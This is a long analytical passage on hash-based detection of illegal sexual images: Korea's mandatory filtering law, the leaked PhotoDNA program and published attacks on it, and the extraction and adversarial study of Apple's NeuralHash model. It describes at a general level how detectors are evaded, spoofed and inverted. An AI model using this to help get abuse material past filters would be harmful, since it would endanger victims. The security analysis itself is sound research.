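*Constitutional Complaint on “Anti-Nth Room Law”* (2022), by Open Net, a Korean digital-rights group that opposes the law, sets out the rules in English. Operators must compare what users want to publish with material that the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) has already ruled illegal, including secretly filmed sexual videos, sexual deepfakes and CSAM, and must block anything that matches. The duty covers social networks, forums, open chat rooms, live-streaming sites and search engines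 that have annual sales of at least 1 billion won or an average of at least 100,000 users a day. It also covers "webhards", Korean file-sharing services, of any size. Operators that fail to comply can face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won, unless they took due care or could not realistically comply for technical reasons.

The law does not cover private conversations, as the communications regulator confirmed in response to public alarm about the chat app KakaoTalk, Jo reports in *Controversy Over 'Private Censorship' Surrounding n-Ban Room Prevention Law*. Even before the law passed, critics complained that it would affect domestic services but miss Telegram, where the crimes had taken place, according to Jo's *Telegram Can't Be Caught, Only Slapping KakaoTalk*.

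Korean officials call the fingerprints in the system "DNA". They work as perceptual hashes, although a deep-learning model computes them. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory, developed the software with the science ministry. The tool only looks for copies of videos already in the database and can't classify a new one, but news reports often describe it as AI that inspects uploads, which makes it sound like a classifier.

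From August 2021, operators could download both the software and the fingerprint database free from a KCSC website, according to Jo's *Stop Distribution of Digital Sex Crime Content*. This helps small companies, but it also gives many operators copies of both parts, and a leak from any one of them could help offenders evade the filter and check which videos the authorities had catalogued. It is not publicly known whether a copy has leaked, or how much of a victim's image someone could reconstruct from one of ETRI's fingerprints.

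### How Korea tests a private tool

Operators may use their own technology instead of ETRI's if it has passed an official performance test within the previous two years. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards body, runs the test. Naver, the largest Korean search company, uses ETRI's software, whereas Microsoft submitted a video version of PhotoDNA for testing, for use in its search engine Bing. *A Study on Test Set to prevent illegal films searches* (Shin, 2023) describes that testing. Shin is Microsoft's national technology officer in Korea and so had an interest in making PhotoDNA look good, but the paper is unusually frank about the failures.

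The test avoids giving illegal videos to anyone who does not already have them. Microsoft first gave its fingerprinting program to the KCSC, which ran it on the illegal videos and returned only the fingerprints. Microsoft loaded these into its own database. The TTA then sent a mixture of fingerprints, some from original or altered clips of the illegal videos and some from ordinary videos. Microsoft's system returned "match" or "no match" for each, and the TTA calculated the score from the log.

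The arrangement also suggests that Korea could replace the hash function in ETRI's software and rebuild the database if a flaw were found, because the KCSC has the original material and has already produced fingerprints for a second tool. This is difficult for list-keepers without the originals.

To pass, a tool had to recognise at least 95.5% of the illegal clips, leave at least 99.9% of the ordinary ones unflagged, and produce the same results when the test was repeated. (A later passage in Shin's paper gives a pass mark of 95% for all three.) With a pass mark of 99.9%, a tool could wrongly flag 1,000 of every million ordinary videos, 20 times the rate the Home Office claimed. If the pass mark for ordinary videos were 95%, it could wrongly flag 50,000 per million.

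Microsoft needed 16 attempts to pass. On the fourteenth, its system flagged no ordinary videos but recognised only 90.1% of the illegal clips. Most of the clips it missed had been altered in the same way. Shin argued that the TTA had applied this alteration in a way that offenders rarely would, and that Microsoft's engineers could not investigate properly because they were not allowed to see the clips. The engineers adjusted the settings before the system passed.

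Shin may be right that the test was unrealistic, but the repeated attempts make the pass less informative. If a company can adjust its tool after each failure and try again, the final score partly reflects how well the tool has been adapted to the TTA's test, and offenders can invent alterations that the test doesn't include. Shin sensibly suggested giving developers lawful videos to watch and experiment with, and keeping the illegal ones for a final check.

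The TTA, the certifying body, tests whether a tool gives the right answer, which is separate from whether an operator runs it securely. In 2024, more than two years after the duty took effect, three of its staff, Lee, Lee and Min, warned in *A Study on the Development Strategy of Security Model* that there were no clear standards for analysing threats to illegal-video detection systems or for designing secure ones. They worried that malware could corrupt the fingerprint database, that an intruder could change the tool's answers on their way back to the operator, and that insiders could misuse their access. Their paper is a design study and does not report an attack.

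### What outsiders know about its mistakes

Earlier Korean filters had performed badly. YTN, a news channel, reported in 2019 that fingerprint filtering failed to recognise altered copies of illegal videos. A senior official at the communications regulator also blamed the lack of a good database. ETRI's software and the KCSC's database were meant to solve both problems.

There is little public evidence on how far they succeeded. In a television debate in June 2026, a researcher from Open Net (2026) said that there had been many errors, but gave no examples or rate. She also said that the authorities did not disclose how they managed the database or how often they updated it. Ordinary users have only black-box access. They can post a harmless video and complain if the filter blocks it, but to find out what the filter misses, they would have to upload illegal material. BT's customers were in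 the same position with Cleanfeed.

Wrong entries are also harder to expose in a fingerprint database than in a list of web addresses. Matti Nikki could visit a site that the Finnish police had blocked and find a violin shop. A fingerprint doesn't lead back to the file it was made from, so a Korean user whose upload fails learns only that the file seems to match something in the database. SBS, one of the country's main broadcasters, reported in *Censorship?* (2026) that outsiders had no proper way to verify that the database was working correctly.

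This secrecy was central to the dispute over whether the law was censorship. The Constitutional Court upheld the law on 23 October 2025, reasoning that the system only compared hashes mechanically with those of content the KCSC had already ruled illegal, and that nobody in government reviewed opinions before publication. Open Net's *Regretting the Constitutional Court’s Decision Upholding the “Nth Room Prevention Act”* (2026) replied that a hash comes from the content, so comparing hashes is an automated way of inspecting it, and that every lawful video must pass this inspection before anyone can see it.

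Open Net is right that the tool examines everything, but recognising a known video is different from judging a new one. The court's reasoning relies on that difference and would not easily cover a compulsory classifier. The reasoning also relies on the database containing what the authorities say it contains. Open Net fears that the government could extend the same system to copyright infringement or subversive speech. That would be technically simple, because operators would only have to load different fingerprints.

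### Still images

The law always applied to still images as well as videos, but at first the government had no suitable tool for comparing images. On 1 July 2026 the regulator, by then renamed the Korea Media and Communications Commission, extended the filtering duty to them. The change affects about 80 companies, including Google, Meta, X, Naver and Kakao, according to *구글·메타·네카오 등, 불법 촬영된 이미지 기술적 차단 의무화* (홍, 2026). The regulator is giving them until 31 December to adjust and helping them adopt a state-developed image tool.

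It also repeated that the system is not censorship because no person looks at the uploads. That protects users' privacy, but a match is enough to stop a post in Korea, so a wrong match blocks a lawful picture before anyone has looked at it. By contrast, Google's classifier only ranks images for human reviewers, and the Home Office expected people to check its flags.

SBS's *Mandatory Image Censorship?* (2026) quoted Kim Min-ho, a law professor at Sungkyunkwan University, who warned that normal pictures would fail to upload because companies did not yet have a large enough image database. The reverse is probably true of a tool that matches fingerprints. A small database mainly causes the tool to miss illegal images, because most of them are not in it, and wrong blocks should become more common as the database grows. Kim's warning would make more sense for a classifier, which can make worse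 judgements if it was trained on too few examples.

Kim's other concern, the cost, is easier to support. The software is free, but forums receive so many pictures that running a deep-learning model on all of them requires expensive graphics processors. The operator of Ruliweb, a Korean gaming forum, told SBS that it might restrict image uploads or move abroad. If smaller forums left, the filter would cover less of what Koreans see online.

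In 2025 operators in South Korea removed or blocked about 141,000 items of illegal sexual content, 22.2% fewer than the year before, according to *Naver, Google, and Kakao Removed or Blocked 140,000 Cases* (Kim, 2026). The government took the drop as a sign that its preventive measures were working. But the number would also fall if offenders had moved to sites that do not filter, or if the tools were missing more of the content.

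In August 2026 the South Korean government published an analysis of 34,628 illegal sites that a victim-support centre had recorded over eight years. 서 (2026), in *정부, '불법사이트 특별수사팀' 신설...배너 수익원도 원천 차단*, reported that 6,683 were still online, and that people in Korea could open 3,832 of them without special software. The sites aimed at Korean viewers held an estimated 2.15 million videos involving Koreans. Someone who wants to publish such a video can therefore use a site that doesn't run ETRI's software instead of trying to defeat it. The government plans to pursue these sites directly, with a special police team, a ban on advertising there, and requests to foreign hosting companies to cut them off.

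## PhotoDNA: the leaked program and the published analysis

Microsoft had been giving PhotoDNA away for more than a decade when it put a video version through Korea's official test. PhotoDNA is the closest thing to a common standard for recognising known abuse images, so more services depended on its secrecy than on any other tool's. Outsiders could run the program from 2021, but nobody published a full account of how it worked until March 2026.

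### Development and licensing

Microsoft and Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009. Farid told Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, that it was designed to make no more than one false match in 50 billion and to recognise 99% of copies.

Officials have repeated PhotoDNA's claimed false-match rate as if someone had measured it. In 2023 the European Commission called it an estimate "based on testing", but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced it to a 2019 report by Farid that gave no method. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, mentions an even lower rate from NCMEC, less than one in a trillion, and suspects that it rests partly on mathematical assumptions.

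It is also unclear what the 50 billion counts. If it counts uploads, a company could check 1.8 billion images a day, Microsoft's old estimate for the whole internet, and raise a false alarm about once a month. If it counts comparisons between two images, then checking one upload against a list of 12.1 million hashes, the size of NCMEC's, produces on average

12,100,000 ÷ 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00024

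false matches. That comes to more than 400,000 a day.

Farid has publicly described the method in outline. The program converts a picture to a standard form, so that large and small copies start out alike, and then measures how the brightness changes from place to place. It outputs 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Operators usually compare two hashes by straight-line distance, as in his average-colour example but with 144 numbers instead of three. If two hashes differed by 5 in every position, the distance between them would be √(144 × 5²) = 60.

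Microsoft never published the exact PhotoDNA algorithm, and it licensed the program free of charge but in confidence. According to Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ*, the installed program required an in-house administrator and an engineering team, which was one reason to offer a hosted version later. The hosted version did not affect the copies Microsoft had already distributed.

PhotoDNA still spread widely. The Next Web counted more than 70 organisations with a copy in 2015, and by 2023 the European Commission put the number of users at over 150. Gmail, Facebook, Reddit and Discord have used it, as have makers of forensic software for investigators. The Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, built a tool called eGlyph on the same method and used it in 2018 to look for extremist videos on YouTube.

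Secrecy gave PhotoDNA some protection as long as the program stayed on operators' servers. According to the blog Educated Guesswork, evading detection and crafting false matches are much harder for someone who doesn't know the algorithm.

But the more organisations hold a secret, the less likely it is to last. Nobody knows how likely each one is to leak its copy, but suppose the chance were 1% per year. With 70 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50%. With 150, it would be about 78%. Organisations that use only the hosted version don't add to the risk, but the makers of forensic software do.

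### The exposure in 2021

Neal Krawetz, a computer forensics researcher who runs the photo-analysis site FotoForensics, had a legitimate reason to want PhotoDNA. He reported suspected abuse images to NCMEC every day and ranked 40th of the 168 services that sent it reports in 2020. According to OSNews' *One bad apple*, NCMEC asked him to sign confidentiality agreements, refused to countersign them and eventually stopped replying. Krawetz instead reconstructed the method from public documents and described his findings in 2021. He considered PhotoDNA less sophisticated than Microsoft made it sound.

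Krawetz worked without the program, so this was not a leak. It is also uncertain how closely his version matched the real one. Steinebach points out that the public descriptions leave some details open, so a programmer who follows them may get different hashes from the same picture. Such a reconstruction can show roughly how the tool behaves, but its hashes may not match those on NCMEC's list.

A compiled copy of the real program became available in the same year. Compiled code is hard for a person to read, but anyone with the copy could run it to calculate the PhotoDNA hash of any picture without learning how the program worked. By December 2021, Athalye's *Inverting PhotoDNA* had shown that machine learning could recover rough body shapes and faces from the hashes.

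Less is known about where the copy came from. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel attribute the available code to "several leaks" without naming a person or company. It could have come from a platform, a forensic tool or more than one source. The program became publicly available in 2021, but an offender may have obtained a copy earlier and would have had reason to keep it secret.

The leak included the program but no hash list. Offenders could use the program to test pictures in private, and researchers could use it to check Microsoft's claims about accuracy. Steinebach mentions "the leaked library" as if his readers will have heard of it.

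### The mathematical description

For more than four years, people could run PhotoDNA but had no complete explanation of how it worked. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first full mathematical description. Maxime Deryck works at Ghent University and the other two at KU Leuven. The three researchers call their function "Alleged PhotoDNA", and it produced the same hashes as the real program on a large database of test images.

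The cautious name has a precedent in cryptography. In 1994 someone anonymously posted the code of RC4, a commercial cipher whose owner had kept it secret. Cryptographers called the code "alleged RC4" because the owner wouldn't confirm it was genuine. The doubt about the PhotoDNA code hardly affects the results, since the researchers also ran their attacks on the real program.

The attacks succeeded in close to 100% of cases and took seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. They could alter a picture so that PhotoDNA missed it but a person would see no difference, and they could give a harmless picture the same hash as another picture. They could also recover the rough shapes in an image from its hash.

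Earlier attacks took hours on several machines in parallel and produced hashes close to the target but not identical to it. The leaked copy was therefore already enough for a patient attacker with good equipment. The published mathematics made most of that work unnecessary. Within weeks of publication, programmers released their own working versions of the function.

Deryck and colleagues used a large and varied set of images and judged the outcome by the hash. Their success rate therefore measures how often they could defeat PhotoDNA, not how often they could defeat a platform that uses it, which may also run a classifier or a second hash function, or act on complaints from users. A slightly looser threshold probably wouldn't be enough to catch the altered pictures, because they ended up far from the originals by PhotoDNA's own measure.

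Whether the researchers should have published is a harder question than whether the address lists should have been leaked. Anyone looking for abuse sites can use a list of them, but a mathematical paper is useful only to someone who can turn it into software, and a skilled attacker could have obtained the program years before. However, other people quickly did turn the paper into software. The best argument for publication is that governments were considering much wider use of tools like this one, based on accuracy claims that no outsider could check.

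### Microsoft's response

The researchers told Microsoft about their findings in October 2025, about five months before publishing them. Preneel (2026) quotes the company's reply in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, a set of lecture slides from June. Microsoft's engineers had decided that the behaviour "does not constitute a security vulnerability" and did not require immediate action. They called it a known limitation of perceptual hashing, which was not intended to provide the guarantees of cryptography.

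The news site CyberInsider reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks affected the version in use. In their companion paper on accidental false matches, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe "constructive discussions" with Microsoft about the shortcomings they had found. That sounds more promising than the reply on Preneel's slides. Microsoft may have been more willing to work on accidental errors than on ones that an attacker has to cause.

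Microsoft is right that specialists already knew about the limitation. Steinebach distinguishes robustness, which is resistance to the ordinary processing that pictures go through online, from security, which is resistance to deliberate attempts to defeat the tool. He writes that designers of such tools often aim only for robustness, and that people tend to overlook this.

The company was less frank in its public description than in its reply. According to Preneel, it still described PhotoDNA hashes as irreversible on its website on 26 April 2026, more than a month after the researchers had published.

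Microsoft does not seem to have announced a new version of the function since March. It may have added checks or changed its thresholds without saying so, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The function itself has probably stayed the same, because a different one would not work with the existing hash lists.

### Whether PhotoDNA is unreliable

Deryck and colleagues conclude that PhotoDNA is "unreliable for the detection of illicit content". The people who run detection programmes disagree, but they have mostly defended the technology in general rather than answered the paper point by point.

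Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, gave one such defence in June in *Separating fact from fiction on the technology used to detect child sexual abuse* (Sexton, 2026). He explains that PhotoDNA was a response to known images that kept recirculating. He says that no single detection method is perfect, but several layers can cover each other's gaps.

There is good evidence that PhotoDNA can do the job it was built for. Steinebach tested it on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, which are difficult to tell apart. At one of the stricter thresholds he tried, it recognised about 90% of the copies that he had recompressed. Of the images that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, more than half were repeats, so many people evidently share old material without disguising it successfully. (The images that nobody detected are missing from that count, of course.)

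Such tools will catch clumsy attempts to disguise an image, but an attacker who has the hash function can evade them nearly every time. Sexton's claim that they can recognise images modified to evade detection is therefore too strong.

The usual answer to concerns about false matches is that people review them. In 2023 a group of academics warned that scanning private messages in the EU would produce millions of errors a day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied in its *EU academic letter response* that critics had once predicted the same of PhotoDNA and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". That is useful evidence about accidental errors on servers, but it can't settle what will happen with deliberate ones, because the attacks had been slow and resource-intensive until then.

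A German case gives a better idea of what review can and can't do. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* reports that in 2024 prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations into innocent people whose social media accounts criminals had hijacked and used to post abuse material. Automated tools flagged the posts, and a prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it. The unit has thirteen prosecutors for this work, so each had about 177 files to read.

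The tools were correct in these cases because the images really were illegal. This suggests that crafted false matches are a poor way to frame somebody, since a criminal who hijacks an account can post a real abuse image instead. Unlike a crafted match, a real image will pass every check until someone investigates who posted it.

Human review doesn't help with evasion, because nobody reviews an image that the tool failed to flag. It is also a weaker safeguard when the scanning happens on users' own devices. A company that scans its server already holds the flagged picture, but with end-to-end encrypted messages a reviewer would have to open a private picture that the company could not otherwise see. Deryck and colleagues consider false matches and leaking hashes particularly serious in that setting, where every phone might hold a large hash database and the system would check billions of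 images a day.

Their conclusion is therefore too broad for a server that looks for ordinary copies and has staff to check the results, but fair for any system that has to withstand people who know how the tool works. Since 2021, no operator of PhotoDNA has been able to assume that offenders lack that knowledge.

### Replacing a deployed hash function

If Microsoft corrected PhotoDNA in a way that changed its hashes, the list-keepers would have to hash the original images again. The computing would be easy. Suppose that one machine can process 100 images a second. For a list of 12.1 million entries it would need

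12,100,000 ÷ 100 = 121,000 seconds,

which is about 34 hours. The difficulty is in getting hold of the images. An organisation that built its list from other people's hashes would have to ask each contributor to do the work again. Preneel cites a database of more than 131 million hashes, offered with a commercial detection product called Safer. If some of the contributors had since deleted their images, those entries would disappear until someone came across the same pictures again and an analyst confirmed them.

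Operators could not all switch on the same day either. An operator that switched before its new list was complete would stop recognising the missing images, so it would have to run and pay for both functions until the list was complete. During that time, an attacker would have to defeat both functions for an image on both lists, but only PhotoDNA for an image that nobody had rehashed. Investigators who exchange PhotoDNA hashes would also need new forensic software.

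Cost may be as much of an obstacle to replacing PhotoDNA as technology. Microsoft gives PhotoDNA away, so it would earn nothing directly from replacing it, and most of the work would fall on charities, police forces and other companies. In an essay for the IWF's 2021 annual report, Farid blamed the failure to protect children online on corporate priorities and weak regulation, and said the limitations were not fundamentally technological.

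It is also unclear what operators should change to. The obvious candidate is PDQ, which Meta has published and which many organisations could adopt without a confidentiality agreement. But Preneel's slides show evasion, crafted false matches and partial inversion for PDQ as well as for PhotoDNA. Operators that moved to PDQ would have a function that anyone can inspect, but after the work of changing over they would still be open to the same kinds of attack.

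## Apple's NeuralHash: a detection model extracted from phones

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for client-side scanning, which checks photos on the user's own device. Every iPhone owner would have a copy of the detection program, so Apple could not ask all recipients to keep it confidential, the way Microsoft could with PhotoDNA. The check would cover only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, and would start in the United States with iOS 15, the next version of the iPhone's operating system.

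### From photo to match

Apple's perceptual hash function, NeuralHash, starts with a neural network, a model that engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. They adjust such a network until two versions of one photo produce similar numbers and unrelated photos produce different ones. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe the rest. The network turns each photo into 128 numbers, which the program treats as a point in space. For each of 96 fixed planes, it works out which side the point lies on. If z is the point and bᵢ the direction that plane i faces, then

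bit i = 1 if bᵢ · z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The 96 bits form the hash. A resized copy of a photo should land on the same side of every plane and so get the same hash. But if the original point lies very close to a plane, a tiny change in the photo can move the point across it and change the hash.

Operators usually treat PhotoDNA hashes as a match when they are close enough, whereas Apple described searching for identical hashes. (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as accepting near matches too.) Child-protection organisations would supply the hashes, and Apple would keep only those supplied by at least two organisations under different governments. It would then blind each hash by transforming it with a secret key that, as Educated Guesswork explains, only Apple knows. Every phone would receive the blinded list as part of the operating system, but no phone could read it.

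Before uploading a photo, the phone would calculate its NeuralHash, look up the corresponding entry in the blinded list and use it to encrypt a small package called a "safety voucher". The voucher would hold the photo's hash and a reduced version of the photo, such as a low-resolution copy. Apple's servers could remove the outer layer of encryption only if the photo matched the list. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) stresses that the user would not learn whether the photo had matched.

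The inner layer used threshold secret sharing, which divides a secret so that nobody can recover it without enough of the pieces. Suppose the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each matching photo gives Apple one point on that line. Apple can't work out the secret from one point, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. With two points, Apple can draw the line and find the secret. With a more complicated curve, Apple would need about 30 points, the threshold it planned to start with. Phones would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches before they reached the threshold.

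Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could open the vouchers of the matching photos, but no others. Apple's servers would then check the reduced photos against the list again, using a different perceptual hash. An Apple employee would look at any that still matched and, if they were CSAM, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

### Why 30

Apple (2021) explained the threshold in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. It compared 100 million innocent photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. It found none in a separate test of about 500,000 images of adult pornography. To be cautious, Apple assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million, and wanted to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

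If a library has N photos and each has a chance p of a false match, the chance of 30 false matches is roughly

(Np)³⁰ × e^(−Np) ÷ 30!

For 100,000 photos and a p of one in a million, Np is 0.1 and the chance is about 3 × 10⁻⁶³. The library would need around six million photos for the chance to reach one in a trillion, so Apple's margin looks large.

However, the formula assumes that false matches happen independently. People often take 30 photos of the same thing, and if one matches by accident, the others may too. The formula also doesn't account for deliberate false matches, as Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out, and someone who can make one of these can make 30.

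### What Apple could keep secret

Apple could keep the readable list, the blinding key and the server hash secret, but NeuralHash itself, the threshold and the matching code had to be on every phone. Apple presented this as a safeguard, because security researchers could inspect the code and confirm that it compared photos only with the blinded list. Apple also promised to give everyone in the world the same software, so that no government could make the company target one person with a special list. But this also meant that an attack developed on one iPhone would work on all the others.

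The design partly followed Kerckhoffs's principle, since the secrecy of the list depended on a key rather than a hidden method. The BPjM leaker had tested guesses against the German list, but nobody could do the same with Apple's blinded list without Apple's key. An attacker couldn't use the phone to test guesses either, because it couldn't determine which photos had matched.

The key did nothing to prevent evasion, because an offender can compare a picture's NeuralHash before and after changing it without seeing the list.

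### The extraction

On 18 August 2021, someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published code that rebuilt NeuralHash to run on other computers. (The Verge, quoted by OSnews, gives the date as 17 August.) Ygvar had found the model in iOS 14.3, which was already on people's phones when Apple announced its plan. Within a couple of hours, another researcher had used the code to make a false match, according to Gizmodo's *Apple's Not Digging Itself Out of This One*. OSnews names the researcher as Cory Cornelius, who produced two different images with the same hash.

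Neither image was on Apple's list, so the pair would not have triggered an alarm, but it showed that people could make NeuralHash produce the same hash for unrelated images. To use the method against Apple, they would also have needed the hash of a listed image. AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3* reported that nobody had yet found the list in test versions of iOS 15. The program, by contrast, was available without a leak because Apple had put it on its customers' phones.

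According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Apple responded that Ygvar had extracted a generic version, not the final one, and that a private algorithm on its servers would check any account that passed 30 matches. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a critic of the plan, replied that he expected the final version to have the same weakness. AppleInsider wrote that the extracted model was probably unfinished because it did not tolerate some ordinary image changes that Apple had said NeuralHash would. Apple never launched the system, so outsiders could not test the version it would have used.

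Apple had described the server hash before the extraction, in the threat review it published on 13 August, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).

### Four attacks on the model

Struppek and Hintersdorf, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, and two colleagues made the first thorough study of the extracted model. They took their copy from a Mac. To check their reconstruction, they hashed 100,000 pictures with it and with a separately extracted version, and only one bit in one hash differed. They used photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and no abuse material.

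To create false matches, researchers used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for Apple's list. They then tried to alter 10,000 unrelated photographs so that each would match a hash on that list, and succeeded with 90.8% of them. The changes were hard to see in most of the altered photographs, but some had conspicuous patches of colour.

Evasion was easier. Three versions of an attack that used the model's inner workings changed the hashes of 100%, 99.95% and 98.2% of the same 10,000 photographs. Accepting near matches would not have helped much, because the most successful version still worked on every photograph when the researchers required about half of the hash's bits to change.

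They also edited almost 1.3 million photographs in ways that anyone could with ordinary software and no knowledge of the model. Some edits changed the hash little, but others changed more than a third of its bits on average. This is arguably the most damaging result for Apple, because keeping the model secret would not have prevented such edits.

Finally, they trained a program to predict what a photograph showed from its hash alone. With 1,000 possible subjects, its top prediction was right 4.3% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. With 85 broader categories, its top ten predictions included the right one 38.6% of the time, against about 12% by chance. One hash reveals little, but thousands from the same person might show roughly what kinds of pictures they keep. Apple's vouchers encrypted the hashes, which would have limited the danger as long as the encryption remained secure.

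Struppek and colleagues concluded that companies should not install NeuralHash or similar systems on people's devices. They thought retraining the network might make it harder to fool, but that a new version would very likely have the same weaknesses, because an attacker who has the model can calculate how each change to a picture affects its hash.

These experiments are better evidence about evasion than about false accusations. If a photograph's hash no longer matches, no later step can catch it, but a crafted false match would still have to pass Apple's server hash and its reviewers, neither of which the researchers could test.

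### How much the false matches mattered

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, answered the title question of his Educated Guesswork post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* with "Not much". He had expected false matches to be possible, and Apple's design already defended against them with the blinded list, the server hash and human review. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher, similarly told Motherboard that an attacker would need access to NCMEC's hashes and more than 30 crafted images, and would only "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images" until Apple filtered them out.

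Rescorla's argument is convincing when it comes to innocent people whom an attacker tries to frame, although Weaver overstated one of the obstacles. As Rescorla noted, an attacker who has a listed abuse image can calculate its hash without NCMEC's database. The remaining defences are the server hash and the reviewers.

The server hash is only useful if it is secret and makes different mistakes from NeuralHash. If attackers had it, they could craft an image that matched under both. If it relied on similar features, an image that fooled one might often fool the other. Rescorla guessed that the two functions might have similar structures and wanted Apple to publish figures on how often they made the same mistakes. He also saw an advantage in keeping this hash on the server, because Apple could replace it after a leak without updating anyone's phone, though the child-protection organisations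 would have to hash their images again.

In *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, the security writer Schneier (2021) wrote that Apple "never seemed to consider the adversarial context of the system as a whole". This is unfair about false matches, since Apple's threat review had discussed deliberate ones before anybody extracted the model, but it is a reasonable complaint about evasion. None of the review's seven security and privacy requirements concerns illegal images that the system fails to detect, and the review gives Apple's count of false matches but no rate for missed copies.

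Rescorla agreed that Apple had no clear defence against evasion. He thought this mattered less because an offender could avoid the system by turning off iCloud Photos. That argument is fair for a voluntary system meant to keep abuse images off one company's servers. It would not apply to a law that required scanning in every messaging app, because users could not turn the scanning off.

### Why the server cannot find what the phone missed

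Apple's server hash could only examine photos that NeuralHash had already flagged. If NeuralHash catches a share c₁ of the illegal images and the server hash confirms a share c₂ of those, the system catches c₁ × c₂, which can never be more than c₁. The false match rates also multiply. If NeuralHash wrongly flags one photo in a million and the server hash wrongly confirms one in a thousand of those, only one photo in a billion reaches a reviewer by mistake.

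Suppose an offender alters 1,000 listed images before uploading them, and NeuralHash misses 990. The server hash could check only the ten that matched, and it would not be run even on those, because ten is below the threshold of 30 and Apple could not open the vouchers. The threshold protects innocent users from accidental matches, but it also means an offender doesn't have to disguise every image successfully.

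To find the other 990, Apple would have had to run the server hash on every uploaded photo. Rescorla noted that Apple already held a copy of each one, so it could have done this, but the plan's main attraction was that Apple would not look at photos that didn't match. Putting the extra hash on the phone would have preserved that privacy, but offenders could then have extracted that hash too.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Bruce Schneier and twelve other security researchers, argues that matching loose enough to catch altered images would flag orders of magnitude more pictures, too many for people to realistically review.

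### The withdrawal

In September 2021 Apple postponed the plan, citing feedback from customers, campaigners and researchers. By mid-December it had removed all mention of CSAM detection from its child-safety page, though a spokesman said the plans had not changed, according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes All References to Controversial CSAM Scanning Feature* (2021). It abandoned the plan in December 2022. KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* quotes Apple's statement that companies could protect children without "combing through personal data".

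Apple (2023) gave fuller reasons for dropping the plan in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a group campaigning for Apple to revive it. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that the system was "not practically possible to implement without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy" of Apple's users. He feared that scanning would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and that governments would want to search for other material, such as political content. In 2021 Apple had promised to refuse such requests, but it now treated the prospect of them as a reason not to build the system.

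Neuenschwander also mentioned innocent parents whom other companies' systems had flagged over pictures of their babies. This argument is weaker against NeuralHash, which looked for copies of listed images and did not classify new ones. The letter does not mention evasion or the extraction, so there is no good evidence that either changed Apple's mind.

Apple kept the model after dropping the plan. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted it from an iPhone running iOS 16.2, and they also found unaltered portraits of different people with the same NeuralHash. They write that the model is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed what it is for. Around the end of 2023, a year after the cancellation, Apple replaced the Mac version with a new one, again without explanation. Researchers did not yet know how the new version worked internally, but they could run it using the files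 on a Mac. Apple told them that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions.

NeuralHash's presence on phones has a plausible innocent explanation. The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple checking images we view in the Finder?* (2023) connects neural hashes with Visual Look Up, a feature that helps people find out what a picture shows. A phone that contains NeuralHash isn't necessarily comparing photos with a list of illegal images. Still, anyone who wants to study the model can get a copy by buying an Apple device.

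## Lists of abuse-image hashes: the record of leaks and what a hash reveals

Outsiders never obtained the list of abuse-image hashes that Apple planned to use with NeuralHash, and the same seems to be true of the lists other companies already use. Nobody appears to have published the NCMEC or IWF hash lists. Either list could still have been stolen without public notice, since a thief would have little reason to announce it and the only record of a breach might be in court papers or a company's private files.

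People who talk about a "leaked hash database" may be thinking of the PhotoDNA program, which leaked without a list of hashes, or of Germany's BPjM-Modul, which contained hashes of web addresses rather than images.

### Hash sets in commercial software

The closest documented case to a leak is the distribution of two American government hash collections to customers of AccessData, which sold software for searching the contents of computers. One feature calculated the MD5 and SHA-1 hashes of every file on a disk and compared them with lists of known files, so that an examiner could skip ordinary system files and go straight to suspicious ones. AccessData's *Known File Filter (KFF) Installation Guide* (2018) offered customers two optional downloads that included hashes of suspected abuse images. One, HashKeeper, came from the National Drug Intelligence Center, which closed in 2012, and the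 other came from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Both dated from 2008.

AccessData's guide covers software for lawyers who search documents in civil cases as well as for forensic examiners. It reserves only a third collection, Project VIC, for law enforcement. This is surprising, because ICE gave its hashes to outside police forces that asked for them, according to the *Forensic Database Tech Digital Evidence Table*, a catalogue from the American standards institute NIST. The guide describes no check on who downloaded the files. Private companies may therefore have held hashes of abuse images for years without anyone stealing them.

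The damage was probably small, because the sets were old and could match only exact copies, and nobody can turn an MD5 hash back into a photograph. The sets were also less reliable than today's lists. Police officers had contributed HashKeeper's entries because they believed the files were connected with child pornography, and the title of one set included the words "or Erotica". AccessData told investigators to consider each set's source before relying on a match.

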